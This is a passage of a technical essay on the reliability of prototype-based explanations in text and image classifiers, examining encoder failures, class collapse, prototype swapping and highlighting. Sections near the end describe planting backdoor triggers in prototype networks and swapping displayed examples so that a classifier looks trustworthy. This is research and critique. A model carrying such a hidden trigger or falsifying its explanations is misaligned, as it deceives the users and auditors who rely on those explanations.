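Here $u$ is the encoded input, $v$ is the prototype, and $w_k$ is the nonnegative weight of dimension $k$. The angle brackets mean multiplying two vectors dimension by dimension, weighting each product and adding up the results. If all the weights are 1, the formula gives ordinary cosine similarity. A dimension with a weight of 0 doesn't affect the similarity.

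Suppose an encoder has two dimensions, the first measuring how much a review is about pizza and the second how positive it is. The input "The pizza was wonderful" is at $(2,1)$. One prototype, "The pizza was awful", is at $(2,-1)$, and another, "Loved every minute", is at $(0,1)$. Unweighted cosine similarity is 0.60 for the first prototype and 0.45 for the second, so the positive review matches the negative prototype. If the dimensions are weighted by 0.1 and 1, the similarities become −0.43 and 0.85. The dimensions of a real encoder rarely have such clear meanings, but the weights work in the same way.

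On AG News, these weights raised the accuracy of the classifier with a BERT encoder from 78.7% to 86.1%. That was by far the largest gain. With the other three encoders, accuracy on AG News rose by between 1.2 and 1.6 percentage points, and on film reviews the weights reduced accuracy with one encoder, MPNet, from 81.1% to 79.6%. A version based on distance instead of cosine gained little, and with BERT on AG News it got slightly worse. (The printed formula for that version multiplies the two vectors where a distance would subtract them, presumably by mistake.)

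The BERT result suggests that much of what made two news articles similar in the original space had nothing to do with their subject. It doesn't show that the weighted similarity is closer to a reader's judgment. The weights favor whatever separates the classes, so if articles in one class tend to carry a news agency credit, that can include the dimensions that detect the credit. Users also can't see the weights. They may guess that topic hardly counted if they know the task is sentiment, but if they compare the two sentences as wholes, they will look for a resemblance that the model ignored.

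### Negation and reversed roles

Recent work on sentence embeddings (the vectors that encoders produce for sentences) has found specific cases where latent similarity differs from human judgement. Negation is the best documented. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives the example of the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". People rated its similarity to a paraphrase at 0.96 out of 1, but eight of nine encoders placed the headline closer to its negation than to the paraphrase, and the ninth placed it equally close to both.

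That example is worse than average. Among pairs of sentences that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the encoders placed the paraphrase closer than the negation in about 77% of cases. Cao also reports that a sentence was closer to its negation than to a sentence on a different topic in 99% of cases. People might well judge similarity the same way, since "The horse is not white" has more in common with "The horse is white" than with a sentence about tax.

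Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, traces the problem to wording. Reversing a sentence's meaning usually takes a word or two, whereas rephrasing it replaces most of the words. In one comparison, reversed sentences had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the originals, on a scale from 0 to 1, and faithful rewordings had about 0.06. The reversal moved the embedding less than the rewording did in all 180 cases. When Frias held the overlap constant, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons, and the two best encoders scored a paraphrase above a reversal between 79% and 90% of the time. The encoders do respond to reversals, but differences in wording can have a larger effect. The test set was small, with 80 pairs.

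Length probably makes this worse, since one "not" is a small part of a long text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about funding for grants. Adding "very well" to it gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, and negating one of the two versions raised the similarity to 0.98. Models that compare whole reviews, such as Proto-Trex, could therefore be more exposed to this problem than models that compare short pieces.

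Encoders also have trouble with who did what to whom. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with two variants. The passive version, "The author was saved by the lawyer", keeps the meaning, while "The author saved the lawyer" swaps the roles. All four language models tested placed the swapped version closer to the original than the passive one. People who rated the same kinds of pairs judged the passive version more similar. The models even placed the swapped version closer than "The attorney rescued the writer", which keeps the meaning but changes the words.

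Learned weights might help with negation but probably not with roles. *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025) found 13 dimensions of BERT's embeddings that score at least 0.8 for negation on its index of importance, and a weight can strengthen those. Cao improved the handling of negation this way, using weights calculated from sets of a sentence, its paraphrase and its negation. Denning and colleagues found little sign of role information in any subset of the hidden units that make up the sentence vector. They did find it in some attention heads, the components that determine how strongly words influence one another, but a prototype layer receives only the finished vector and can't use them. Denning and colleagues tested models trained only to predict words, so sentence encoders may do better. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*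 (2026) similarly reports that models encode synonymy and antonymy in specific internal activations, but that overall similarity doesn't reflect these relations.

How much this matters for prototypes depends on the task. In sentiment classification, a missed "not" often leads to the wrong label, which lowers accuracy and gives developers a reason to fix the problem. In topic classification, a missed "not" doesn't affect the label. An article reporting that regulators approved a merger could match a training article reporting that they blocked one, and both would correctly count as business news. The user would then see an example that contradicts the input, which is a bad explanation unless the user understands that only the topic counted. Nobody seems to have measured how often text prototype classifiers show such examples.

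### When only the label is left

During fine-tuning, the encoder learns to ignore much of what is irrelevant to the task, but it can also lose the differences between texts of the same class, which is known as class collapse.

The training losses of ProtoTEx allow the encoder to treat all sentences of a class as identical. Suppose it sent every propaganda sentence to a single point $a$ and every other sentence to a single point $b$, with the 19 propaganda prototypes at $a$ and the remaining prototype at $b$. Every prototype would lie exactly on a training sentence, so $\mathcal{L}_{p1}=0$, and every training sentence would lie exactly on a prototype, so $\mathcal{L}_{p2}=0$. The linear layer could separate the two classes, and larger weights would push the classification loss toward zero. But every propaganda sentence would be equally close to every propaganda prototype, so the choice of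 displayed example would be arbitrary.

Real training stops well short of this, though the losses push in that direction. Any small differences that remain within a class still determine which training example is nearest, and the losses don't require those differences to matter to a reader.

Sourati and colleagues give examples from a model with 16 prototypes trained on DBPedia. The nearest training examples to one prototype were entries on Yevgeni Balyaikin, a Russian footballer, and Gigi Morasco, a character in the American soap opera *One Life to Live*. DBPedia labels both as "Agent", a category that covers people, organisations and fictional characters. The nearest examples to another prototype were entries on a US Marine Corps air station on Okinawa and a Turkish seaside resort, both labelled "Place". A user shown the footballer's entry as the reason for a classification would learn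 little beyond the label, which the model had already given.

A third prototype was much better. Its nearest examples were two US Supreme Court cases, one from 1820 about the boundary between Indiana and Kentucky and one from 2004 about detainees at Guantanamo. The paper presents only these three prototypes in this way, but Sourati and colleagues say the features they could identify in the prototypes were mostly driven by the class label.

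Besides fine-tuning, another possible reason is the small number of prototypes. With 16 prototypes for nine classes, there are fewer than two per class, so most of them have to be broad. The researchers retrained only the last layer of the encoder, because training didn't converge when they retrained all of it. That limits how far the encoder could have moved from its pretrained state, although retraining the last layer alone may be enough to move a class's examples closer together. Comparing the same prototypes with a frozen and a retrained encoder would help separate these causes.

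Fine-tuning on a task about meaning doesn't necessarily help either. *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers* (2021) tested language models fine-tuned to recognize paraphrases among sentences with nearly the same words. The models' match with human judgements of phrase similarity didn't improve and tended to get worse.

### Seventeen sentences for twenty prototypes

ProtoTEx shows a related kind of collapse, in which the prototypes crowd together. As a result, without normalised distances, the lists of sentences nearest to its prototypes contained only 17 different sentences in total. A user could have seen several prototypes listed as separate reasons but illustrated by the same few sentences.

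Das and colleagues explain that the classification loss separates propaganda from ordinary sentences but doesn't affect how the propaganda prototypes are spread out. The prototype losses don't spread them out either. $\mathcal{L}_{p1}$ is low when each prototype is near some training sentence, even if 18 other prototypes are near the same one. $\mathcal{L}_{p2}$ is low when each sentence has a prototype nearby, and if the sentences form a tight cluster, prototypes bunched in the middle can achieve this as well as evenly spread ones. Prototypes that are bunched together have nearly the same neighbours.

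Their remedy, instance normalisation, rescales the distances. For each sentence, it subtracts the average distance and divides by the standard deviation:

$$\tilde d_j=\frac{d_j-\bar d}{\sigma_d}$$

If the average is taken over the prototypes, distances of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. To score well, a prototype now has to be closer to a sentence than the other prototypes are, which pushes each one towards different sentences. After normalisation, the lists contained 88 different sentences, almost all of which belonged to only one prototype. Macro-F1 also rose from 0.69 to 0.75.

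However, distances of 10, 11 and 12 also become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. A sentence far from every prototype can therefore get the same scores as one that almost coincides with a prototype. If the normalisation works this way, "this sentence resembles that one" means only that it resembles that prototype more than the others, and the user can't tell from the explanation when nothing in the training data is a good match.

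There is some evidence that the prototypes also differ in ways a reader could recognize, though having 88 different sentences doesn't guarantee it. The dataset sorts propaganda into 18 types, such as name-calling and exaggeration, but ProtoTEx learned only whether a sentence contained propaganda. Das and colleagues still found that different prototypes attracted different mixtures of these types. This suggests that the propaganda class hadn't collapsed completely and that some of the remaining variation was meaningful.

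### A feeding frenzy and a witch hunt

Das and colleagues illustrate their explanations with a sentence about then US senator Al Franken, in which a scandal "has set off a feeding frenzy" among people searching for further misconduct. ProtoTEx correctly classified the sentence as propaganda. The paper lists three similar training sentences. In the first, Trump and others see an investigation as a witch hunt. The second is a question about whether the FBI thinks people won't speculate about what happened. In the third, the father of a "Muslim spy ring" member passed a USB drive to a Pakistani senator.

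"Feeding frenzy" and "witch hunt" are both images of a mob chasing a victim, which could explain the first match but not the other two. The second sentence is a rhetorical question, and the third is an accusation with an ethnic label. Das and colleagues say the common feature is propaganda phrasing and highlight the relevant phrases in the table, but they note that the highlights don't come from the model. Without the highlights, a reader could just as well conclude that the sentences match because they are all about American political scandals and investigations.

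The displayed examples fit both readings because they share both a style and a subject. If the model responds to loaded language, it should also catch propaganda about farming or football, but if it responds to the subject, it will flag neutral reporting on other scandals. One could test this by rewriting the Franken sentence in neutral terms, writing a loaded sentence on an unrelated subject, and checking which of the two stays closer to the same prototypes.

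### Whether language encoders start with an advantage

Defenders of text prototypes could reply that pretrained language encoders track meaning better than image backbones track appearance. There is good evidence that language encoders track meaning. Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki (2025), in *Compositionality and Sentence Meaning*, collected human similarity ratings for 2,800 pairs of sentences, with about 20 ratings per pair. On the ordinary pairs, the similarity of OpenAI's embeddings correlated at 0.89 with the human ratings.

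The researchers built a second group of pairs in which shared words would be a poor guide to shared meaning, such as "The professor asked the student for help" and "The student asked the professor for help". On these pairs, the correlation was only 0.18. DefSent, the best of the standard sentence encoders, reached 0.49. On the ordinary pairs, averaging the vectors of the individual words gave 0.80, so much of the encoders' success there could come from shared vocabulary.

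Relying on shared words isn't entirely bad for prototypes, because a reader can see those words and easily follow an explanation based on them. But the reader may assume that the model also took into account how the words fit together. The high correlation also applies to encoders built for comparing sentences, and a prototype classifier that fine-tunes its encoder may lose some of this advantage. Testing the second half of the claim, which compares the two kinds of encoder, would require human ratings of both on a common scale. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* collected human similarity ratings for image prototypes, but there seems to be no equivalent for text prototypes and the inputs they match.

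Training on human judgements can narrow the gap. When Fodor and colleagues fine-tuned a sentence encoder on a random sample of their rated pairs, its correlation with human ratings on the difficult pairs rose from 0.17 to at least 0.8. Training on only the ordinary pairs raised the correlation to just 0.4, so the ratings have to cover the kinds of difference that matter. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) instead fine-tunes encoders on contrasting examples that a language model wrote, to make them more sensitive to negation and hedging. A prototype classifier could use an encoder like these and keep it frozen.

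Kim and Ha (2026), in *Engram Memory Network*, tried to make image prototypes resemble their inputs more closely. Their network stores 2,000 training images as prototypes. It repeatedly blends the encoded input with the prototypes that match it best, then uses the result to classify and reconstruct the image. Reconstruction is meant to preserve details that classification alone would discard. Averaged over five datasets, the displayed images were 17% closer to the inputs than those of the best rival. But when Kim and Ha removed the reconstruction loss from the final stage of training, the results on the dataset they checked barely changed. Removing two other losses, which spread use across prototypes and limit how many each image relies on, hurt the results more.

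They measured resemblance with LPIPS and DISTS, two automatic scores that approximate human perception, and list the lack of human judges as a limitation. LPIPS relies on the features of a neural network, so the test uses one network's measure of similarity to evaluate another's.

Their other test is more useful for text. They trained each network on 20 broad categories of images, each made up of five narrower ones, and hid the narrower labels. They then measured how often the best-matching prototype came from the same narrow category as the input. The rate was 39.9% for the Engram Memory Network and 19.5% for the best rival, ProtoPFormer. The paper gives the chance level as 1%, but picking at random from the correct broad category would give about 20%. By that standard, even the best rival showed no sign of finding anything finer than the broad label, which is the same problem as with the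 footballer and the soap-opera character.

DBPedia's categories are hierarchical too, so researchers could run this test on a text prototype classifier without new labels. They would train the classifier on the nine broad classes and count how often it matches a footballer's entry with another athlete's.

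## Exchanging the prototypes after training

Projection links a prototype to its displayed example by searching a collection of encodings for the nearest one, and the search works just as well on a different collection. In *Birds look like cars*, Hubert Baniecki and Przemyslaw Biecek projected the prototypes of a bird classifier onto encodings of car photographs, and the network still classified most of the birds correctly.

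### A bird classifier with car prototypes

The network, ProtoViT, is based on ProtoPNet and classifies the same 200 species. Its encoder, a vision transformer, turns an image into patch vectors, each of which can include information from the other patches. Each prototype consists of up to four patch vectors. ProtoViT matches these with patches of the input and adds up the cosine similarities, so the highest possible score is 4.

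Baniecki and Biecek first trained ProtoViT in the usual way. They then searched 8,144 photographs of cars for the patches most similar to each prototype, put the encodings of those patches in the prototype's place, and adjusted the linear layer to the new prototypes. This requires full access to the model. The table gives the accuracy on bird photographs, averaged over five runs:

| Encoder | Bird prototypes | Car prototypes, swapped in after training | Car prototypes, projected during training |
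|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.7% | 74.5% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 83.6% | 77.1% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 77.8% | 68.6% |

With the best encoder, swapping the prototypes lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. The result was almost the same as the 85.8% reported for ProtoViT with bird prototypes.

The last column shows a cruder method, which uses the cars at the normal projection step. ProtoViT requires each prototype to come from its own class, so the researchers assigned the cars to bird species at random. This left only about 40 candidate photographs for each prototype, which probably had to move further as a result. That would explain the larger drop in accuracy. The researchers also tried birds from 13 species that the network was not trained on. Using these at the projection step lowered accuracy by 4.6 points on average, compared with 12.5 for cars, even though only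 about ten photographs were available per species. This suggests that the drop depends on how far the prototypes move, but the paper reports accuracies and not distances.

The explanations from the altered network look absurd once someone sees the whole photographs. In one case, the network predicted a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because its eye resembled a headlight, with a score of 3.23 out of 4. It also matched the blue parts of a lazuli bunting with the blue parts of a car.

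### Why the accuracy survives

When a prototype moves, its distance to an input can't change by more than the prototype moved. Suppose the prototype moves from $p$ to $p'$. Going from the input $x$ to $p'$ by way of $p$ is never shorter than going straight there, so $\lVert x-p'\rVert\le\lVert x-p\rVert+\lVert p-p'\rVert$. This is the triangle inequality. The same argument with $p$ and $p'$ exchanged limits the change in the other direction, so

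$$\bigl|\,\lVert x-p'\rVert-\lVert x-p\rVert\,\bigr|\;\le\;\lVert p'-p\rVert$$

This holds whatever $p'$ encodes, whether a bird, a car or random noise.

The invented sentiment classifier shows the effect. With its positive prototype at $(0,1)$, it gave the review at $(0.2,\,0.9)$ a probability of 0.80 of being positive. Now suppose the encoder places an unrelated sentence, "The museum opens at nine", at $(0.1,\,1.0)$, and somebody moves the positive prototype there. The squared distance from the review to that prototype becomes

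$$(0.2-0.1)^2+(0.9-1.0)^2=0.02$$

instead of 0.05. The probability becomes $1/(1+e^{-1.43})$, or about 0.81. The prototype moved by only 0.1, and no other move of that size could have taken the probability for this review outside the range from about 0.79 to 0.81.

Honest projection onto "Great food, kind staff" at $(0.3,\,0.6)$ would move the prototype a greater distance, 0.5. The model computes only distances, so it cannot select a sentence for being about food.

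The guarantee that Chen and colleagues proved for projection is similar, since its limits on how far prototypes can move don't depend on what the new location depicts. For prototypes of the wrong classes, the limit is at most about a fifth of the distance to the nearest patch of the input. *ProtoPShare* (2020) uses the triangle inequality for a related purpose, to bound how much the logits change when an image network merges several prototypes into one.

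ProtoViT uses cosine similarity, which follows a similar rule. If every vector is scaled to length 1, a similarity score changes by no more than the distance between the old prototype and the new one. Cosine similarity depends only on a vector's direction, so a car patch can replace a bird patch even if their encodings differ greatly in length.

But the bound may not explain the whole result, because some car patches could be far from the prototypes they replaced. Adjusting the linear layer can make up for that. With vectors scaled to length 1, a weighted sum of cosine similarities equals the similarity to a single combined vector:

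$$\sum_j w_j\,\langle x,p_j\rangle=\Bigl\langle x,\;\sum_j w_j\,p_j\Bigr\rangle$$

In a space of $n$ dimensions, $n$ prototypes can be combined to give any vector, as long as none of them is a combination of the others. ProtoViT has 2,000 prototypes, and its patch vectors have a few hundred dimensions. Ignoring the patch-matching step, the linear layer could therefore rebuild much of the old decision rule from car prototypes, even distant ones. The prototypes would then work as a coordinate system, and what they showed would hardly matter.

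### Whether the original prototypes meant anything

Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". They find it surprising that a network can recognise birds by their similarity to cars, and they take this as evidence that prototypes aren't specific to the subject the network learned. They expect the swap to work with other pairs of datasets.

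The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that the displayed example doesn't constrain the computation. It doesn't follow that the original prototypes meant nothing. A prototype's location can be meaningful because of the inputs that score highly there, and a short move leaves most of those inputs the same. The paper's own examples illustrate this. After the swap, the bird patches closest to one prototype were black wings, those closest to another were bellies, and those closest to a third were orange. "Responds to black wings" could have been a fair description of the first prototype both before and after the swap, but a picture of a black car door isn't. (Baniecki and Biecek warn that confirmation bias makes such descriptions unreliable.)

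If the accuracy came mostly from adjusting the linear layer, we can infer even less about the original prototypes from the experiment. It would show that an accurate classifier can be built on similarities to cars, but the unaltered network might still have relied on meaningful bird parts. Swapping in random car patches instead of the nearest ones, and adjusting the linear layer as before, would help separate the two explanations. If accuracy stayed high, the prototypes would be serving mainly as coordinates, whereas a collapse would mean that closeness to the original prototypes matters. The paper doesn't include this comparison.

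The swap does show that a network's accuracy is no evidence that the displayed examples explain anything, because the network with car prototypes is also accurate. This rules out a common defence of prototype networks, in which designers report that their network is about as accurate as an ordinary one and present its prototypes as the reasons for its decisions.

### Text classifiers with projection

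Nobody seems to have repeated the swap on a text prototype classifier. Baniecki and Biecek mention text versions of the design but tested the swap only on images. The cause is present in every text model that projects its prototypes, including ProSeNet, ProtoryNet, the whole-text version of Proto-Trex, and the classifier in *This Reads Like That*. The critique therefore carries over to these models but remains unconfirmed.

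*This Reads Like That* would be a good model to test it on. Fanconi and colleagues fix the prototypes before training ends, so if someone supplied unrelated sentences for the last projection, the linear layer could still adjust to them during the remaining training. The model compares sentences by weighted cosine similarity, so the same bound applies once the weights are included.

The effect of exchanging prototypes is harder to predict for ProtoryNet. Hong and colleagues compute similarity as $e^{-d/10}$, where $d$ is the distance, so a score changes by at most a tenth of the distance the prototype moves. But only the best match for each sentence reaches the LSTM. If a sentence is about equally close to two prototypes, a tiny move can change which is closer, and the LSTM then receives a score for a different prototype. A swap could therefore do more damage than the small changes in similarity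 suggest.

How well a swap works also depends on whether unrelated sentences lie near the prototypes. A frozen encoder tends to separate texts by topic, so a sentence about museums may be far from any prototype of a restaurant review. Fine-tuning for sentiment removes some of that separation, which should make unrelated replacements easier to find. An attacker can also search far more texts than the 8,144 photographs in the car experiment. The number of prototypes affects how much the linear layer can repair. ProtoTEx's 20 prototypes are too few to serve as a full set of coordinates for a space with hundreds of dimensions.

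Some text models have many more prototypes. In *Proto-lm*, Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023) built a text prototype classifier on several pretrained language models and varied the number of prototypes. With RoBERTa-large, whose vectors have 1,024 dimensions, accuracy generally rose up to about 1,000 prototypes, then levelled off or rose only slightly. Xie and colleagues suggest that further prototypes stop adding useful features once there are as many prototypes as dimensions. The levelling off would also be consistent with prototypes working mainly as coordinates, though it doesn't prove that they do.

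### Text classifiers without projection

PIP-Net, an image network, has no projection step, so nobody can use projection to change its prototype vectors. Baniecki and Biecek describe it as safe from the swap for that reason. But its interface still has to search a collection of images for patches to show for each prototype, and someone could supply a different collection without changing the network's predictions.

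The same applies to several text models. In ProtoTEx, changing the collection of sentences changes the explanation without lowering accuracy. Proto-lm has a step called projection, but it only assigns each prototype the text of the nearest training example and doesn't move the prototype's vector. Without a projection step that moves the vector, it is easier to produce a false display.

Even without an attacker, the displayed examples don't always distinguish the prototype vectors in these models. In Proto-lm, several prototypes can have the same nearest training example, so the user sees the same text for vectors that give different scores. Xie and colleagues varied how many prototypes each training example pulled towards itself. As this number rose, far fewer prototypes had a displayed example of their own, but accuracy rose slightly, so accurate decisions evidently didn't depend on distinct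 examples.

*Prototype Language Models* deliberately omits projection because each prototype is meant to cover a range of likely next words, and any single position in a text has only one. The prototypes nevertheless stay close to real text, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94 to 1.00 to the nearest context. But even at 0.94, the bound for cosine similarity allows an input's similarity to the prototype to differ from its similarity to that context by as much as 0.35.

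*ProtoSiTex* adds another step, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, summarises what the pieces of training sentences nearest to each prototype have in common. A summary of several pieces may describe a prototype's location better than one example would. But a mistaken or altered summary wouldn't affect the predictions either, so the classifier's accuracy wouldn't reveal it.

### Whether a reader would notice

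A swapped sentence is probably easier to notice than a swapped patch, because a sentence usually makes its subject clear, while a small crop of a headlight can pass for an eye. Someone who enters a restaurant review and gets a sentence about museum opening hours should suspect that something is wrong.

But an attacker could choose a less obvious replacement. Suppose a classifier of toxic comments has learned to flag a dialect, and one of its prototypes lies on a harmless comment written in that dialect. Replacing that comment with a nearby one that is openly abusive would make the model look better than it is, and the new example would seem more convincing than the real one.

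A user study by Das and colleagues gives some idea of how people react to sentences that don't fit. Participants saw a news sentence with five training sentences and had to predict whether ProtoTEx would classify it as propaganda. When the training sentences were chosen at random, participants were unable to answer 23.3% of the time and predicted correctly 43.3% of the time. When the training sentences were those nearest to the model's most influential prototypes, the figures were 8% and 50%. Random examples made people less sure, but they still usually gave an answer. Das and colleagues didn't ask participants whether the examples seemed out of place, and the random sentences came from the same collection of news articles, so they would have been less conspicuous than sentences about an unrelated subject.

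An auditor with the training data can run two checks that most users can't, because they don't have that data. If the model projects its prototypes, the auditor can search the training data for the displayed sentence, which reveals a swap if the attacker took the replacement from somewhere else. Encoding the displayed sentence again and comparing it with the stored prototype doesn't reveal the swap, because the new prototype matches its new sentence exactly. If the model doesn't project, the auditor can repeat the search for the nearest training sentence and check that it gives the same result.

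### Hidden triggers

Baniecki and Biecek also tested backdoors, hidden changes that make a model give a wrong answer when the input contains a particular mark, called a trigger. They used PIP-Net to classify photographs of skin lesions and X-rays of bones. The trigger changed the prediction about 85% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images usually fell by no more than about five percentage points. In one version of the attack, the explanation stayed close to the original and didn't point to the trigger. In the other, it showed misleading evidence for the wrong answer. Looking through all the prototypes wouldn't necessarily expose the backdoor, because the images used to display them contain no triggers. They suggest that concept bottleneck models, which base decisions on concepts that people have named, may be safer, but they knew of no backdoor tests on those models.

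There is much less evidence about text classifiers. The attacks that Sourati and colleagues ran on text prototype classifiers alter the input, not the model, so they don't show whether such a model could contain a hidden trigger. But a language encoder can learn to respond to a rare phrase just as an image encoder can learn to respond to a mark, so the cause of the problem is present in text too.

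In a model like ProtoTEx, a trigger could change the label only by changing the input's distances to the prototypes. The user might therefore see an example that clearly doesn't fit, such as an ordinary news sentence for an input that is blatant propaganda, but the explanation wouldn't show which phrase was responsible. PIP-Net at least marks image patches, and in some of the failed attacks the marked patch was the trigger.

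## What the user is shown: patches, whole sentences and highlighted words

A marked patch can reveal a trigger only if the prototype's score came from that patch. In part-prototype networks, some of the score can come from elsewhere in the photograph. ProtoPNet's encoder has many layers, and most of them mix in information from neighbouring positions. By the last layer, the vector for a cell in its 7 by 7 grid may depend on the entire photograph, although the cell appears to describe only a square of 32 by 32 pixels.

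ProtoPNet does not account for this when it draws the region for the user. It stretches the grid of 49 similarity scores to the size of the photograph, fills in the gaps between them smoothly, and puts a box around the highest values. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) calls the mismatch between the box and the pixels that influenced the score "spatial misalignment".

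### Testing the marked region

Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, tested the display by deleting pixels. They blacked out the pixels that the display ranked as most important, up to 2% of the image, and recorded how much of the prototype's score remained. If the display is right, little should remain. (The printed formula has this ratio upside down, but the text makes the intended meaning clear.)

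They compared the stretched grid with prototype relevance propagation (PRP), which traces the score back through the encoder's layers to the pixels. Besides ProtoPNet, they tested ProtoTree, which feeds its prototype scores into a decision tree. These are the results for bird photographs with a ResNet-50 encoder:

| Network and display | Score left, prototype images | Score left, test photographs | Prototypes that seem to show background | Test patches that seem to show background |
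|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, stretched grid | 39% | 71% | 2.1% | 8.8% |
| ProtoPNet, PRP | 31% | 61% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| ProtoPNet, random pixels | 77% | 93% | – | – |
| ProtoTree, stretched grid | 98% | 95% | 35.4% | 51.9% |
| ProtoTree, PRP | 78% | 65% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| ProtoTree, random pixels | 99% | 98% | – | – |

For ProtoTree, the stretched grid was barely better than choosing pixels at random. It also made the network look biased toward the background. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a patch as background if less than 5% of it overlapped the bird. By that standard, more than half of the test patches seemed to show branches, sky or water with the stretched grid, but almost none did with PRP. A user who saw the stretched grid might therefore have rejected ProtoTree for comparing branches, even though the bird contributed too. The displays differed less for ProtoPNet, probably because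 its photographs were already cropped to the bird.

Sacha and colleagues tested the reverse, changing only the pixels outside the box. They define the misalignment of a prototype $p$ on a photograph $x$ as

$$\Delta=\max_{\bar x}\ \lVert s(p,f(x))-s(p,f(\bar x))\rVert$$

where $s$ gives the whole grid of similarity scores and $\bar x$ can be any version of the photograph that differs only outside the marked region. If $\Delta$ is zero, nothing outside the region matters. In practice, they searched for a harmful change with 40 steps of projected gradient descent, then measured how far the box moved, how much the score fell, and how many prototypes from wrong classes overtook the original. In one of their examples, the score fell by 75% although the pixels in the box stayed the same.

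Of the four networks tested, ProtoPNet did worst on every measure except the movement of the box. Because the search allowed larger changes than the faint noise in the stomach attack, it shows that outside pixels *can* control the score, but not how much they contribute in an ordinary photograph. Sacha and colleagues reduced the problem by passing each training image through the network a second time with everything outside the region masked, and penalising any difference between the two grids of scores. This lengthened training by about 40%.

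A better display only partly solves the problem. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) applied PRP to three networks and added noise outside the regions it marked. PRP was most reliable for PIP-Net, followed by ProtoPNet, and least reliable for ProtoPool, whose classes share prototypes. They conclude that this kind of display works best when the encoder keeps different features separate.

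They also checked whether each prototype keeps matching the same part of the bird, using a version of Huang and colleagues' consistency score. (Huang and colleagues also proposed a stability score, which measures whether the matched part stays the same when the image is slightly altered.) Consistency was low for all three networks, though slightly better for PIP-Net. A prototype that looked like a beak detector in one photograph could match several other parts across the test set. But the retrained networks were less accurate than the published ones, and PIP-Net had a 7 by 7 grid instead of its usual 28 by 28, which may have made its matches less precise.

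### Three readings of one match

Models such as ProtoTEx, which compare whole sentences, avoid spatial misalignment because they don't mark a location. The user sees two sentences and a score, but has to guess which property of the sentences produced the score.

Suppose somebody enters "We waited forty minutes and nobody apologised", and the classifier displays the training sentence "The waiter forgot our order and never said sorry". There are at least three plausible readings of this match, and each predicts that a different new sentence would also be close to the prototype:

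| What the model may have matched | New sentence that should also score highly |
|---|---|
| Restaurant service, good or bad | "Our server was quick and friendly" |
| A missing apology | "The airline lost my suitcase and never said sorry" |
| A complaint of any kind | "The soup was cold and the bread was stale" |

The explanation looks the same under all three readings, but the difference matters a lot to someone deciding whether to trust the classifier. Under the first, the model could place praise next to complaints. Under the second, it could miss complaints that don't mention an apology. Only the third would be a good basis for sorting reviews by sentiment.

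Image prototypes have a similar ambiguity, since a wing may have matched by colour, shape or texture. This happens because a single similarity score combines many properties. The same is true of text, so this critique carries over. The propaganda example about Al Franken shows the ambiguity in practice, although nobody seems to have measured how often readers of text prototypes guess wrong about why a prototype matched. A whole sentence is more ambiguous than an image crop because it could have matched on its topic, tone, grammar or any of its words, while the crop at least rules out the rest of the photograph.

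Scoring the new sentences in the table against the prototype would help distinguish between the readings, like the test suggested for the Franken sentence. Xu-Darme and colleagues describe a similar method for images, by Nauta and colleagues, which changes the colour or shape of things in a photograph and records how each change affects the similarity score. A text version would need rewrites that change only one property of a sentence, which is harder than changing only the colour of something in a photograph.

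ProtoryNet encodes each sentence of a document separately, so when it marks a sentence as the match for a prototype, the similarity score can't have come from a neighbouring sentence. The reader still has to work out what the matched sentence has in common with the prototype sentence.

### Highlighting words after encoding

Several newer models highlight words or phrases, which should reduce the ambiguity. Whether the highlights can be trusted depends largely on whether the model splits the text before or after encoding it.

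Proto-lm encodes first. Its language model reads the whole text and produces a vector $h_t$ for each token $t$. A small additional layer then gives each token an attention weight $\alpha_t$, with the weights adding up to 1, and the model represents the text as

$$S=\sum_t \alpha_t\,h_t$$

The prototype layer compares $S$ with every prototype, and the interface shades each word according to its weight. However, $h_t$ describes a token in its context. Every layer of BERT or RoBERTa can mix information from all the other tokens into each token's vector, so the vector for "good" can contain a great deal of information about a "not" earlier in the sentence.

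In an invented example of how this affects the highlighting, a single dimension measures how positive a text is. In "The food was good", the token "good" has the value 1. In "The food was not good", the encoder has mixed in the negation, so "good" has the value −0.8. If "good" has an attention weight of 0.9 in both sentences and the other tokens have values of 0, $S$ is 0.9 for the first sentence and −0.72 for the second. The second review matches a negative prototype, and the interface shades "good" as the main reason, although deleting "not", which is barely shaded, would reverse the match.

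In image networks, spatial misalignment comes partly from stretching a grid of scores and partly from each position's vector depending on other positions. Xie and colleagues correctly note that the stretching can't be transferred to language, but the dependence on other positions is present in Proto-lm. The critique therefore carries over, but it is unconfirmed because nobody appears to have tested Proto-lm the way Sacha and colleagues tested image networks. A text version of that test would keep the most strongly shaded words, search for replacements for the others, and measure how far the similarity to the best-matching prototype can fall.

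The highlighting is also limited because, unlike the image heatmaps, it doesn't vary by prototype. Proto-lm calculates the attention weights before it compares the text with any prototype and uses the same $S$ for all of them, so the input is shaded identically for a prototype about acting and one about plot. The shading can indicate which tokens the model emphasised overall, but not why the text matched one prototype instead of another.

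### Dividing the text before encoding

Dividing the text first gives a more reliable location. In *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning*, Wei and Zhu (2024) describe how ProtoLens does this. It slides a window over the text, usually five words wide, encodes each window separately, and measures its cosine similarity to each prototype. A small network reads these similarities and chooses a position $\mu$ and a width $\sigma$ for the span that belongs to that prototype. Each position $x$ in the text then gets the weight

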